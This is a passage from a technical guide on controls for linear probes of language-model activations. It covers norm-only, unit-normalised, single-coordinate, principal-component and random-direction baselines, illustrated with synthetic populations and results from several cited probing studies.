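The three synthetic populations introduced earlier had nearly the same probe score, which came from one outlier coordinate in A, a difference in length in B, and a small shift in each of 1,000 coordinates in C. With ideal weights, the tests give the following AUROCs.

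| Population | Original probe | Norm-only baseline | Unit-normalised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one outlier coordinate | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| B: length along a shared direction | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.5 |
| C: a small shift in every coordinate | 0.987 | 0.5 | 0.987 |

In B, the norm separates the classes better than the probe does, because the cosine adds noise to the probe's score. Dividing the score by the norm removes the only difference between the classes. In C, by contrast, the norms have the same distribution in both classes and vary by only about 2 per cent, so dividing by them hardly changes the order of the examples.

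Population A scores high on both tests. The outlier makes up most of the squared norm, so the norm closely tracks it. Normalising does not remove the outlier, because a vector with a larger outlier also has a larger fraction of its length in that coordinate. After normalisation, the outlier averages about 0.78 for the negatives and 0.84 for the positives. The normalised value increases with x/√N, where x is the outlier and N is the sum of the other squared coordinates. N varies by only about 4.5 per cent, so normalising barely changes the order of the examples.

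Normalisation makes the outlier coordinate harder to learn. It reduces the gap between the class means on that coordinate from 10 times to about 3.4 times the noise in any other coordinate. With 200 training examples per class, a difference-of-means probe would score about 0.95 on unit vectors, compared with 0.990 on raw ones. A modest drop after normalisation can therefore come from estimation error and need not mean that length carried part of the signal.

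A high norm-only score is compatible with both A and B, and the unit-normalised probe distinguishes them. A high score on unit vectors is compatible with both A and C. The norm distinguishes those two here, but only because the outlier is positive in both classes. If a single coordinate were −45 for the negatives and +45 for the positives, the norms would be equal, and both tests would give the same result as for a distributed code.

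### Centring before normalising

Many pipelines first subtract the mean training vector or standardise every coordinate. This changes what the norm-only baseline and the probe with the norm removed each test. The centred norm, ‖h − μ‖, measures an example's distance from the training mean, which may have little to do with the length of the original vector.

| Population | Centred norm | Probe on vectors centred, then normalised |
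|---|---|---|
| A: one outlier coordinate | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| B: length along a shared direction | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| C: a small shift in every coordinate | 0.5 | 0.99 |

In A, the baseline drops from 0.990 to chance because centring, like standardisation, leaves the two class means equally far from zero.

The change in B is worse because it reverses the conclusion. The middle of B lies 43.2 units from the origin along the shared direction m. Short vectors lie nearer the origin than that point and long ones lie beyond it, so after centring the two classes point in opposite directions along m. Rescaling every vector to length one preserves this difference in direction. The probe therefore scores 0.99 on vectors of equal length, and a researcher could conclude that the signal is directional when the classes differ only in norm.

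Dividing by the raw norm first avoids this. Standardising afterwards is harmless because every input to the probe then depends only on the direction of the original vector. The centred norm is still useful because, unlike any linear probe, it can detect a class that lies closer to the middle of the data than the other, as the country texts did.

### Normalising before or after pooling

When an example is an average over many tokens, a researcher can normalise each token's vector before averaging or normalise the average itself. Only normalising the average produces vectors of length one.

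The norm of an average of unit vectors depends on how closely their directions align and on how many there are. In Mitra and Kumar's model of averaged activations, with the values they used, each token's vector has a norm of about 65. If every token's vector is first scaled to unit norm, a 30-token average has a norm of about 0.24 and a 100-token average about 0.18. The averages for short and long texts still differ in norm by almost a third, the same difference as without scaling.

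Normalising each token before averaging also keeps a token with an enormous norm, such as a first token with a massive activation, from dominating the average. The average itself still needs normalising afterwards.

If the probe was trained on averaged vectors, the baseline should use the norm of the average. The average of the token norms can behave quite differently. In Mitra and Kumar's model, that average is about 65 for texts of any length, so it would not distinguish short texts from long ones.

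### The last stored layer

Most current language models normalise the residual stream once more after the last block, before turning it into predictions. A common form is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

y_j = g_j·h_j/√(‖h‖²/d).

Doubling the length of h leaves y unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The norm of y is √d times the norm of the vector with entries g_j·u_j, where u = h/‖h‖, so it depends only on the direction of h and on the gains.

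Software can apply this step without making it obvious. Yen used the Hugging Face library to store the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 blocks. In the version Yen used, the last hidden state is the output of the final RMSNorm, while the others are the raw residual stream. The mean norm fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28. Yen confirmed the cause of this drop in the library's source code and warns that layer 28 is not on the same scale as the other layers.

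In that study, Yen trained the probe on a standard dataset of conflicts between a text and a model's own knowledge, then applied it without retraining to the claims from the biographies. Its AUROC for separating true from altered years was 0.98 at layer 28 but 0.53 at layer 22. After correction for the number of layers tested, the probe beat random directions only at layer 28, and only for two of the three ways of drawing them. Layer 28 was also the only layer whose activations had passed through an additional normalisation. The result may still be correct, but it cannot be treated as the end of a trend across layers.

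If the classes differ in length at every layer, as in population B, the norm-only AUROC will be high through the raw layers. If the gains are all equal, it will drop to 0.5 at the last stored entry, as will the linear probe's score. A researcher who tested only that entry would miss the length difference that exists everywhere else in the model. Unequal gains can cause the opposite error, because two classes of equal length can have different norms after the final step if one of them has more of its length in coordinates with large gains.

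The problem usually shows up as a sudden change at the end of a plot of mean norm by layer. Capturing the last block's output before the final normalisation avoids it.

### Mean activation in brain imaging

Brain researchers have had a related problem with functional MRI, which measures activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. In multi-voxel pattern analysis, a classifier learns to tell two conditions apart from the values of all the voxels in a region, and it could succeed just because the whole region is more active in one condition. *Decoding the Brain* distinguishes analyses that average over a region from those sensitive to the pattern across its voxels. Johnson and Johnson (2014), in *Decoding individual natural scene representations during perception and imagery*, classified which of four scenes a person was viewing or imagining. They converted each trial's activity values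 to z-scores to control for differences in overall activation between trials. *Different Neural Activities for Actions and Language within the Shared Brain Regions* rescaled the voxels so that every region had a mean of zero before training its classifier. Unlike the norm, mean activation is a weighted sum with equal weights, so a linear classifier can compute it exactly. In populations B and C, the best probe is the mean of the coordinates. In both, a mean-only baseline would match the probe and subtracting the mean would remove the signal, so these controls could not distinguish a difference in length from a code spread over every coordinate.

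### Probing with Noise

*Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) introduced a test of the norm to language processing. It used two kinds of sentence vector, each made by averaging the vectors of the words in the sentence. The word vectors came from GloVe, which assigns each word a fixed vector of 300 numbers, and BERT, an early transformer that computes a vector of 768 numbers for each word from its context.

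Their method destroys either the norm or the direction of a vector and keeps the other. To remove the norm, they drew a random length for each sentence, uniformly between the smallest and largest norms in their data, and rescaled the vector to it. To remove the direction, they replaced all the coordinates with random numbers and rescaled the result to the sentence's original length. Applying both steps leaves nothing to learn, and the scores fell to 0.5, as expected. After each change they retrained the probe, a small neural network with 100 hidden units, and averaged the AUROC over 50 runs.

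The experiments used ten standard tasks. Some concern the surface of a sentence, such as its length or which of 1,000 words it contains. Others concern grammar, such as the tense of the main verb or the depth of the syntactic tree. In two tasks, the probe has to detect whether a sentence has been altered. Bigram shift swaps two neighbouring words, and semantic odd man out replaces a noun or verb with a different one.

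| Task | GloVe: intact | GloVe: norm randomised | GloVe: only norm left | BERT: intact | BERT: norm randomised | BERT: only norm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.548 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.505 |
| Word content | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.504 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.501 |
| Subject number | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.500 | 0.907 | 0.908 | 0.499 |
| Object number | 0.781 | 0.774 | 0.499 | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.500 |
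| Tense | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.501 | 0.914 | 0.912 | 0.501 |
| Coordination inversion | 0.549 | 0.544 | 0.500 | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.505 |
| Tree depth | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.514 | 0.775 | 0.771 | 0.500 |
| Top constituents | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.533 | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.509 |
| Bigram shift | 0.502 | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.938 | 0.937 | 0.556 |
| Semantic odd man out | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.527 |

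Randomising the norm lowered scores by at most 0.011 with GloVe and less than 0.005 with BERT, so none of the high scores in the table depended on the norm. Klubička and Kelleher conclude that the norm still carries some information. GloVe's carries information about sentence length, word content, tree depth and top constituents (the main parts of a sentence's syntactic structure), and BERT's about top constituents and the two kinds of disturbed sentence. Some of these effects are tiny. An AUROC of 0.504 can count as significant because the 99 per cent confidence intervals describe variation between the 50 runs, not between samples of sentences.

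However, the method probably understates how well the norm predicts the label. The neural network had to infer a vector's length from hundreds of random coordinates, which is much harder than being given the length. Klubička and Kelleher also report correlations between norm and label, which allow a rough check. For bigram shift in BERT the correlation is −0.324, with disturbed sentences having shorter vectors on average. If the two classes are equally large and their norms are roughly Gaussian with equal spread, scoring sentences directly by −‖h‖ would give an AUROC of about 0.69, not 0.556. For semantic odd man out, the correlation of −0.231 corresponds to about 0.63, almost as high as the 0.640 of the probe on the intact vector.

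In that last case, the norm alone would nearly match the probe, yet the probe does just as well when the norm is random, so the direction must contain information that overlaps with what the norm provides. A strong norm-only baseline is therefore not enough to show that a probe depends on the norm. Showing this also requires testing the probe on unit vectors or on vectors with random norms.

Klubička and Kelleher preferred random norms to unit vectors because normalising left a trace of the label. They measured length with both the Euclidean norm and the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. When they divided BERT's vectors by the Euclidean norm, the L1 norm's correlation with bigram shift strengthened from −0.387 to −0.436. Random rescaling weakened it to −0.098. For a vector of fixed Euclidean length, the L1 norm depends only on direction, so the leftover correlation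 reflects direction, although Klubička and Kelleher treat it as norm information that normalisation missed. The L1 norm of a unit vector is large when the coordinates have similar absolute values and small when a few coordinates dominate. Random rescaling obscures this property with noise, but the direction still contains it. If a label correlates with this property, outlier coordinates are an obvious possible cause.

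Two later studies with the same method gave mixed results. In *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, Klubička and Kelleher (2023) trained a probe to decide which of two words names the more general category, as "direction" does for "north". With only the norms left, the result for GloVe vectors depended on the training text. The AUROC was 0.662 for vectors trained on artificial text, which they had generated by random walks through WordNet, a database of word relations. It was 0.500, or chance, for vectors trained on ordinary web text. With the vectors intact, the web-text vectors scored higher (0.933, compared with 0.882).

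In the second study, *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) expected BERT's norm to help detect idioms. They reasoned that an idiom such as "spill the beans" disturbs a sentence much as a misplaced word does. Their results did not support this, as the norm alone scored 0.499, while BERT's intact vectors reached 0.841. They attribute some irregular results to limitations of their dataset, which has only 1,205 sentences, and regard the role of the norm as an open question.

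### Truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models

The broadest comparison in current language models comes from research on *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Some recent methods rotate the activation vector towards a concept and keep its norm fixed, on the assumption that direction encodes concepts. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) tested that assumption with separate linear probes on the raw vector, the unit vector and the norm alone.

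The experiments used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets. TruthfulQA tests truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews labelled as positive or negative, and CivilComments contains online comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives accuracies in per cent as raw / unit / norm-only.

| Model | TruthfulQA | SST-2 | CivilComments | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 73.6 / 74.0 / 56.2 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 51.0 | 78.6 / 78.4 / 48.1 | 83.6 / 83.8 / 51.0 |
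| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.2 / 66.5 / 56.1 | 87.5 / 87.5 / 52.9 | 76.1 / 76.5 / 54.6 | 79.5 / 79.9 / 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.1 / 70.1 / 57.9 | 91.5 / 91.4 / 51.0 | 80.6 / 80.2 / 52.9 | 87.3 / 86.9 / 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 / 80.6 / 51.5 | 92.8 / 93.0 / 49.7 | 84.0 / 84.0 / 56.8 | 88.9 / 88.9 / 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.6 / 81.1 / 53.8 | 92.5 / 92.4 / 53.4 | 84.0 / 83.9 / 53.1 | 88.5 / 88.4 / 47.9 |
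| Gemma-2-9B-it | 57.6 / 58.4 / 51.7 | 71.6 / 71.0 / 48.8 | 65.9 / 65.0 / 46.6 | 75.4 / 74.5 / 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 86.0 / 85.5 / 50.5 | 92.0 / 92.5 / 45.2 | 83.9 / 84.5 / 47.1 | 91.2 / 91.0 / 52.4 |

In population C, removing the norm changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points, and in 10 of the 28 cases accuracy was slightly higher with unit vectors. The norm-only baseline averaged 51.9 per cent accuracy. These results are the best evidence that probes for concepts like these often do not reflect a difference in norm.

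TruthfulQA is a small exception, where the norm scored above 50 per cent in all seven models and averaged 54. The highest value, 57.9 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.61 if the norms were Gaussian with equal spread. The raw probe for that model reached only 70.1, so the norm's score is not negligible by comparison. But the unit-normalised probe also reached 70.1, so any information the norm contributes is also available from the direction.

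The Gemma results show that norms can vary widely without predicting the label, so a lack of variation cannot simply explain the low norm-only scores. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the norm's coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for the last token of the prompt at three quarters of the model's depth. Averaged over ten collections of text, it was between 6 and 9 per cent in the Llama and Qwen models and 53 per cent in Gemma. On CivilComments it was 82 per cent in Gemma, yet the norm classified only 46.6 per cent of the comments correctly.

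They also found that the norms varied least after the last block in every model. The same pattern would appear if the activations were stored after a final normalisation, so the check described above is necessary before treating the pattern as a property of the residual stream.

The result depends on token position. When Aparin and Gaintseva pooled all the tokens of the prompts, the coefficient of variation rose to between 100 and 479 per cent, largely because the first token in Llama and Qwen models has a very different norm from the other tokens. This variation affects probes that read mixed positions or averages that include the first token, but not probes that always read the last token.

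The best of the 28 raw probes reached 92.8 per cent, or an AUROC of about 0.98 under the Gaussian formula, and most were well below that. Scores of 0.99 and above tend to come from synthetic prompts built from a few templates, where it is easier to introduce a consistent difference in length or format between the classes by accident. This comparison contains no dataset of that kind. Film reviews and online comments vary in so many ways that such a difference is unlikely.

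Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the concepts are encoded primarily in direction. Their results support this, but "direction" here means only what remains of an activation after dividing it by its norm. A single coordinate that was positive for favourable reviews and negative for hostile ones could produce the same pattern of scores.

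## Single-coordinate baselines

The *single-coordinate baseline* takes the coordinate that best separates the classes in the training data and measures its AUROC on held-out data. If the result is close to the probe's AUROC, the rest of the vector adds little to the ranking, even if the probe has many non-zero weights. This baseline can distinguish a distributed code from a single coordinate that is negative in one class and positive in the other, which norm-only baselines and unit-normalised probes can't do.

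### Running the baseline

1. Take the same vectors as the probe, with the same split into training and test examples.
2. For each coordinate j, compute the AUROC of its value h_j on the training examples. Call it A_j.
3. Choose the coordinate with the largest |A_j − 0.5|. If its A_j is below 0.5, use −h_j as the score.
4. Compute the AUROC of that score on the test examples, once, and put a bootstrap interval around it.

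Centring and standardisation don't affect a single-coordinate baseline, because they leave the examples in the same order on each coordinate. Dividing each vector by its norm changes that order, so a probe trained on unit vectors needs a baseline computed from unit vectors.

Ties need care with MLP neurons that output exactly zero on most inputs. Suppose a neuron is active on 30 per cent of the positives and none of the negatives. Its AUROC is only 0.65, because the other 70 per cent of the positives tie with every negative and each tie counts as one half.

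### Why the choice needs separate data

The best of several thousand coordinates will look informative on the data used to choose it, even if none of them is. With 100 examples per class, the AUROC of a useless coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.041 around 0.5. Among 4,096 independent useless coordinates, the largest deviation in either direction is typically about 3.8 standard deviations, so the selected coordinate has an AUROC of about 0.65 on the training data but averages 0.5 on new examples. With 1,000 examples per class, the inflation shrinks to about 0.05, and with only 20 per class, the selected coordinate's training AUROC would usually exceed 0.8. Correlations between real coordinates make the inflation somewhat smaller.

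The same thing happens when the coordinates carry a weak signal. In population C, the synthetic example with a small shift in each of 1,000 coordinates, every coordinate has a true AUROC of 0.53. With 200 training examples per class, the highest-scoring one would appear to have an AUROC of about 0.62.

A researcher who also searches over layers has to choose the layer on the training data too. In a model with 28 layers and 3,584 coordinates per layer, the search covers about 100,000 candidates. Under cross-validation, the researcher has to repeat the selection in every fold, and the coordinate chosen each time is worth recording. Getting the same coordinate in every fold is good evidence of a local code. If the choice keeps changing, several coordinates are probably about equally good.

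### Outlier coordinates in fine-tuned models

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) gave an early demonstration, in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, that one coordinate can provide most of a classifier's accuracy. They fine-tuned eight small transformers on five two-class tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, and then tried each task using only a threshold on the coordinate with the largest variance. They set the threshold and its direction on the training data and measured accuracy on the validation data, averaged over four runs.

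The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the models, first for the full model and then for the single coordinate.

| Task | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 91.8 / 91.7 | 91.9 / 77.6 | 94.4 / 63.9 | 94.5 / 92.2 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 87.8 / 85.9 | 90.1 / 69.7 | 92.8 / 59.7 | 91.4 / 91.4 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 61.6 / 59.7 | 61.0 / 55.6 | 76.6 / 70.3 | 71.9 / 47.7 |
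| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 78.9 / 74.1 | 84.8 / 76.0 | 86.2 / 80.7 | 79.7 / 63.3 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 89.4 / 86.9 | 90.1 / 68.3 | 91.0 / 81.5 | 85.9 / 80.5 |

Rudman and colleagues report that GPT-2 lost at most about 3 per cent of its accuracy on every task except MRPC, where it lost 6 per cent. BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Pythia-70M lost between 21 and 36 per cent on QNLI. Because these losses are relative, they can make a failure look partial. For example, Pythia-410M lost 34 per cent on RTE, which left its accuracy below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

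The failures partly reflect how Rudman and colleagues chose the coordinate. When they tried every coordinate of BERT on QNLI, the outlier with the fifth-largest variance lost only 0.56 per cent, while the one with the largest variance lost about 22 per cent. A coordinate can vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the label, so ranking by variance can miss the best one. Ranking by training AUROC avoids this problem.

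All of these models had also been fine-tuned on the task they were tested on. Fine-tuning pushes the final activations towards whatever separates the labels most easily, and a coordinate that is already large is easy to use for this. The results show that one coordinate can encode a label, but they are weaker evidence about probes on models that were never trained to predict the label.

### One coordinate compared with all of them on 113 tasks

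Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, using two Llama models without fine-tuning them. They used 113 two-class tasks on subjects such as geography, public figures, biology and mathematics, and read the last token's activations at the middle layer. For each task, they shortlisted 512 coordinates by the difference between class means, fitted a one-variable classifier to each, chose the one that did best on validation data and scored it on test data. Searching all the coordinates gave the same average scores to two decimals.

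They ran the same test on three other kinds of unit: MLP neurons, sparse autoencoder units, and units inside their own meta-model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rebuilds activation vectors from a small number of active units. The meta-model is a large network trained to generate realistic activation vectors.

| Model and unit | Number of units | Best single unit, AUROC | All units, AUROC |
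|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, residual-stream coordinate | 2,048 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Llama 1B, MLP neuron | 8,192 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Llama 1B, sparse autoencoder | 16,384 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Llama 1B, meta-model | 196,608 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, residual-stream coordinate | 4,096 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Llama 8B, MLP neuron | 14,336 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Llama 8B, sparse autoencoder | 131,072 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
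| Llama 8B, meta-model | 98,304 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

For a typical task, no single residual-stream coordinate comes close to the full probe. Under the Gaussian formula, an AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to a gap of 2.2 standard deviations between the classes, and 0.77 to a gap of about 1.0. Luo and colleagues conclude that the raw activations encode these concepts in a distributed way. That seems right on average, but an average over 113 tasks can hide some in which one coordinate matches the probe, so the baseline is still needed on each new dataset.

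The meta-model takes residual-stream vectors as input, so its units cannot contain more information about the label than those vectors do. Yet its best single unit reaches 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the best residual-stream coordinate, so how local a code looks depends partly on which units are used to represent it.

### How the result depends on the axes

Unlike the norm tests and the full probe, the single-coordinate baseline depends on which axes describe the activation space. If a rotation R replaces every vector h with Rh, the norms stay the same and a probe with weights Rw gives the same scores that w gave before, but the single-coordinate baseline can change completely.

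In population C, for example, we can rotate the axes so that the first one points along the direction that weights all 1,000 old coordinates equally. The new first coordinate is the sum of the old ones divided by √1000. Its mean is −1.58 for the negatives and +1.58 for the positives, with a standard deviation of 1, so its AUROC is 0.987. The other 999 coordinates are now noise. The rotation raises the best single-coordinate AUROC from 0.53 to 0.987, although only the axes have changed.

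A random rotation has the opposite effect on population A, in which one outlier coordinate carries the label. It spreads the outlier across all the coordinates, so even the best one contains only about a tenth of it.

| Population | Full probe | Best coordinate | Best coordinate after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one outlier coordinate | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.77 |
| B: length along a shared direction | 0.990 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
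| C: a small shift in every coordinate | 0.987 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

These are true AUROCs. With limited training data, the selected coordinate would often not be the best one. The norm-only baseline is still necessary because the classes in population B differ only in norm, and no single coordinate has an AUROC above 0.56 there.

A single-coordinate result is therefore most informative when the network's computation depends on the choice of axes, in which case the space has a *privileged basis*. MLP neurons have one because the block applies its activation function φ to each hidden unit separately. The block computes W_out φ(W_in x), and for a general rotation R, φ(Rz) ≠ Rφ(z), so rotating the hidden units before φ would produce a different network.

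The residual stream is different, because the blocks read from it and write to it through matrices. One can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by a rotation R and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse of R, and the rotations cancel. The RMSNorm step before each block divides by the vector's length, which rotation preserves, and its learned gains can become part of the next matrix. The rotated transformer gives the same output as the original for every input but can have a very different single-coordinate baseline.

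In practice, training still favours some residual-stream axes. Adam, the usual training algorithm, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the axes. In 2023, Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Chris Olah tentatively attributed the unusual coordinates they found in transformer residual streams to this feature of Adam. Massive activations are further evidence, since they occur in a few fixed coordinates and would be spread across all of them if the axes were arbitrary. Some residual-stream axes are therefore clearly special, but the evidence for the rest is weaker.

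The results for Llama 8B are consistent with this, since its MLP neurons did better than its residual-stream coordinates (0.82 compared with 0.77). But there were also three and a half times as many neurons as coordinates to choose from. In Llama 1B the difference was only 0.02, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

### A single direction is not a single coordinate

Every linear probe uses a single direction, because its score w·h depends only on the component of h along w. That direction may involve one coordinate or many. The probe for population C, for example, weights 1,000 coordinates equally. Finding that a signal lies along one direction therefore doesn't show how many coordinates carry it.

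The distinction matters for a result on *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as true. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three datasets. The models read correct and hallucinated answers from the datasets rather than writing their own. The probes used the activation vector at the last token. The AUROCs below are averages over the nine model-dataset pairs.

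| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference between the class means | 0.834 |
| The same direction plus four others | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

The collapse to 0.499 would happen with almost any dataset. Lee and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the direction between the class means is necessary, and they conclude that a single shift along this direction dominates the signal. But removing every vector's component along that direction makes the two class means equal, which leaves logistic regression with nothing to learn. When all the weights are zero, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the difference between the class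 means on that coordinate, and all those differences are now zero. Because the loss is convex, the best weights are therefore all zero. Population C would collapse in the same way, although its signal is spread over 1,000 coordinates.

The collapse also doesn't show that the rest of the vector was useless to the probe. Suppose the positives are at (1 + t, t) and the negatives at (t, t), where t varies from example to example with a standard deviation of 1. The means differ only on the first coordinate, which has an AUROC of 0.76. A probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first makes no mistakes. Removing the first coordinate leaves only t, and the AUROC falls to 0.5. The second coordinate doesn't predict the label by itself, but the probe can use it to cancel the noise in the first. The best hallucination probe probably benefits from similar noise cancellation, because discriminant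 analysis, which adjusts the mean difference for correlated noise, closes 73 per cent of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

Probes limited to a subset of coordinates give better evidence of how many coordinates matter. Lee and colleagues ranked the coordinates with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, then fitted new probes to the highest-ranked ones. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.896 with 50 coordinates, 0.919 with 100 and 0.933 with 200, compared with 0.950 for all coordinates in the same experiment. Only 4 of the top 20 coordinates were the same across the five folds, which rules out a small fixed set of hallucination coordinates, at least in these axes.

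The code is not much like population C. A hundred coordinates chosen at random reached an AUROC of 0.840, but they would reach only about 0.60 if about 4,000 independent coordinates contributed equally to an AUROC of 0.95. Many coordinates must therefore carry overlapping information. A low single-coordinate baseline can result from either this kind of redundancy or thousands of separate small contributions. Testing random subsets of different sizes can distinguish the two.

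Magnitude may also play some part. In one comparison, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve to the activation norm across layers and gave a classifier only 12 numbers describing the curve's shape. The classifier reached 0.773. Those numbers draw on many layers and can contain more information than the norm at the probed layer, so this is not a norm-only baseline for their probe, but it makes one worth running. They did check answer length, which had an AUROC of at most 0.610.

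The single direction also differs between datasets. The average cosine between the mean differences for two datasets was about 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA split by question category. In a small trial on answers the model wrote itself, the direction learned from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477. Lee and colleagues therefore limit their claims to supplied answers.

### Principal components

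A principal-component baseline can find a concentrated signal that does not line up with any coordinate. The *first principal component*, PC1, is the direction along which the activation vectors vary most. Rotating the axes does not change the baseline's result.

In a transformer with massive activations, PC1 mostly measures magnitude. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that PC1 accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the ten language models they studied. In Pythia-1.4B, the correlation between an activation's norm and its position along PC1 was above 0.999.

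They also trained probes on four text classification tasks: the sentiment of film reviews, the sentiment of product reviews, the topic of news articles and the emotion in short messages. The probes read activations averaged over the first 64 tokens. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent for four of the eight models tested.

| Model | Full vector | PC1 removed | PC1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 38.2 |
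| Pythia-1.4B | 83.9 | 83.9 | 38.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2 | 86.3 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.4 | 86.6 | 39.8 |

Random guessing would average about 35 per cent, because two of the tasks have two classes, one has four and one has six. The direction with most of the variance therefore carries almost no information about these labels, and the probes do just as well without it. This agrees with Aparin and Gaintseva's finding that the norm hardly predicts sentiment or toxicity in natural text.

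Delisle and Tan estimated PC1 from 50,000 activations on Wikipedia text, separately from the four tasks. Computing it on the probe's own dataset can be misleading if the label is the largest source of variation there. In population C, the variance along the best probe's direction is 3.5, because it includes the difference between the classes, while the variance in every other direction is 1. With enough examples, PC1 would be the best probe's direction and score 0.987, although the signal has nothing to do with magnitude. Datasets built from a few templates are especially prone to this problem because little varies in them except the label.

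### Random directions

A random-direction baseline measures how much of the label a researcher can recover without fitting a direction to it. The researcher draws each weight of w from a Gaussian distribution and scores every example by w·h.

The average AUROC over many random directions is uninformative because it is 0.5 for any dataset, even one in which every random direction separates the classes perfectly. This is because a direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn, and their AUROCs add up to 1. The spread of the AUROCs is informative, and in Yen's small comparison it covered most of the scale. The sign-corrected average, computed after choosing each direction's sign on the training data, is also informative. When a paper reports that random directions score 0.5 or 0.6, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which average it is.

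With enough data, the sign-corrected average would be about 0.57 in population A, 0.54 in B and 0.52 in C. For two Gaussian classes whose noise is the same in every direction, it is

1/2 + arctan(d′/√(2d))/π,

where d is the number of coordinates and d′ is the separation achieved by the best probe. With 4,096 coordinates and a probe AUROC of 0.99, this gives 0.51. A much higher value suggests that the label affects a few directions with unusually large variance.

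Those directions are often the ones that reflect magnitude. Each principal component contributes the same share of a random projection's expected variance as it does of the total variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 has 97 per cent of the variance, so random projections mostly measure PC1.

Delisle and Tan predicted several properties of a text from single directions, including *surprisal*, which measures how improbable the next token was under the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 explained 31.9 per cent of the variance in surprisal, almost the same as the 31.8 per cent explained by the norm. The 95th percentile for 32 random directions was 32.3 per cent, but it fell to 0.8 per cent for random directions at right angles to PC1. Most of PC1's variance in this model comes from the first token of a text, so the predictions probably rely on surprisal being different there.

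A probe that beats random directions orthogonal to PC1 may therefore still be measuring magnitude, and one that only matches ordinary random directions may be measuring the same magnitude signal they do. Reporting both comparisons makes sense. With only 32 draws, the 95th percentile depends on the highest one or two values, so several hundred draws would be better.

Random directions can also test whether the coordinate axes are special. Because the single-coordinate baseline picks the best of d candidates, it should be compared with the best of d random directions, chosen on the same training data. In population A, the best coordinate scores 0.99 and the best random direction about 0.77. In population C, the best random direction scores slightly higher than the best coordinate.

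### When the coordinate is the representation

A high single-coordinate baseline is sometimes a discovery rather than a warning, because it can reveal a single unit that tracks the concept. In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 hidden units tracked sentiment, even though the training data had no sentiment labels. They used a threshold on this *sentiment neuron* alone to classify a standard set of film reviews, and got about 92 per cent right, within one percentage point of a linear classifier that used all the units.

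A single-coordinate baseline would have nearly matched the full probe here, as it does in population A. But Radford and colleagues had other evidence that the unit represented sentiment. Its value rose and fell within a review as the writer praised or criticised the product. When they fixed it at a high or low value and generated new reviews with the network, the reviews were positive or negative, respectively. The axes were also meaningful, because this type of network updates each hidden unit through its own gates.

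If a coordinate that wins the baseline has a typical value hundreds of times the median, or also separates classes for unrelated labels, an outlier is the more likely explanation. Another easy check is to read the texts on which the coordinate is highest. Luo and colleagues did this for a meta-model unit that predicted with an AUROC of 0.99 whether an athlete played baseball, and the three web pages that activated it most were all about baseball. A coordinate with massive activations would instead be largest at first tokens and full stops, whatever the text was about.

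## Measuring what a probe adds beyond magnitude

A probe can score 0.99 without relying on the norm, even when a norm-only baseline also scores 0.99. Each score means that about one pair in a hundred is in the wrong order, and the probe and the norm may misorder different pairs. Telling whether they carry the same signal requires comparing how they rank individual examples.

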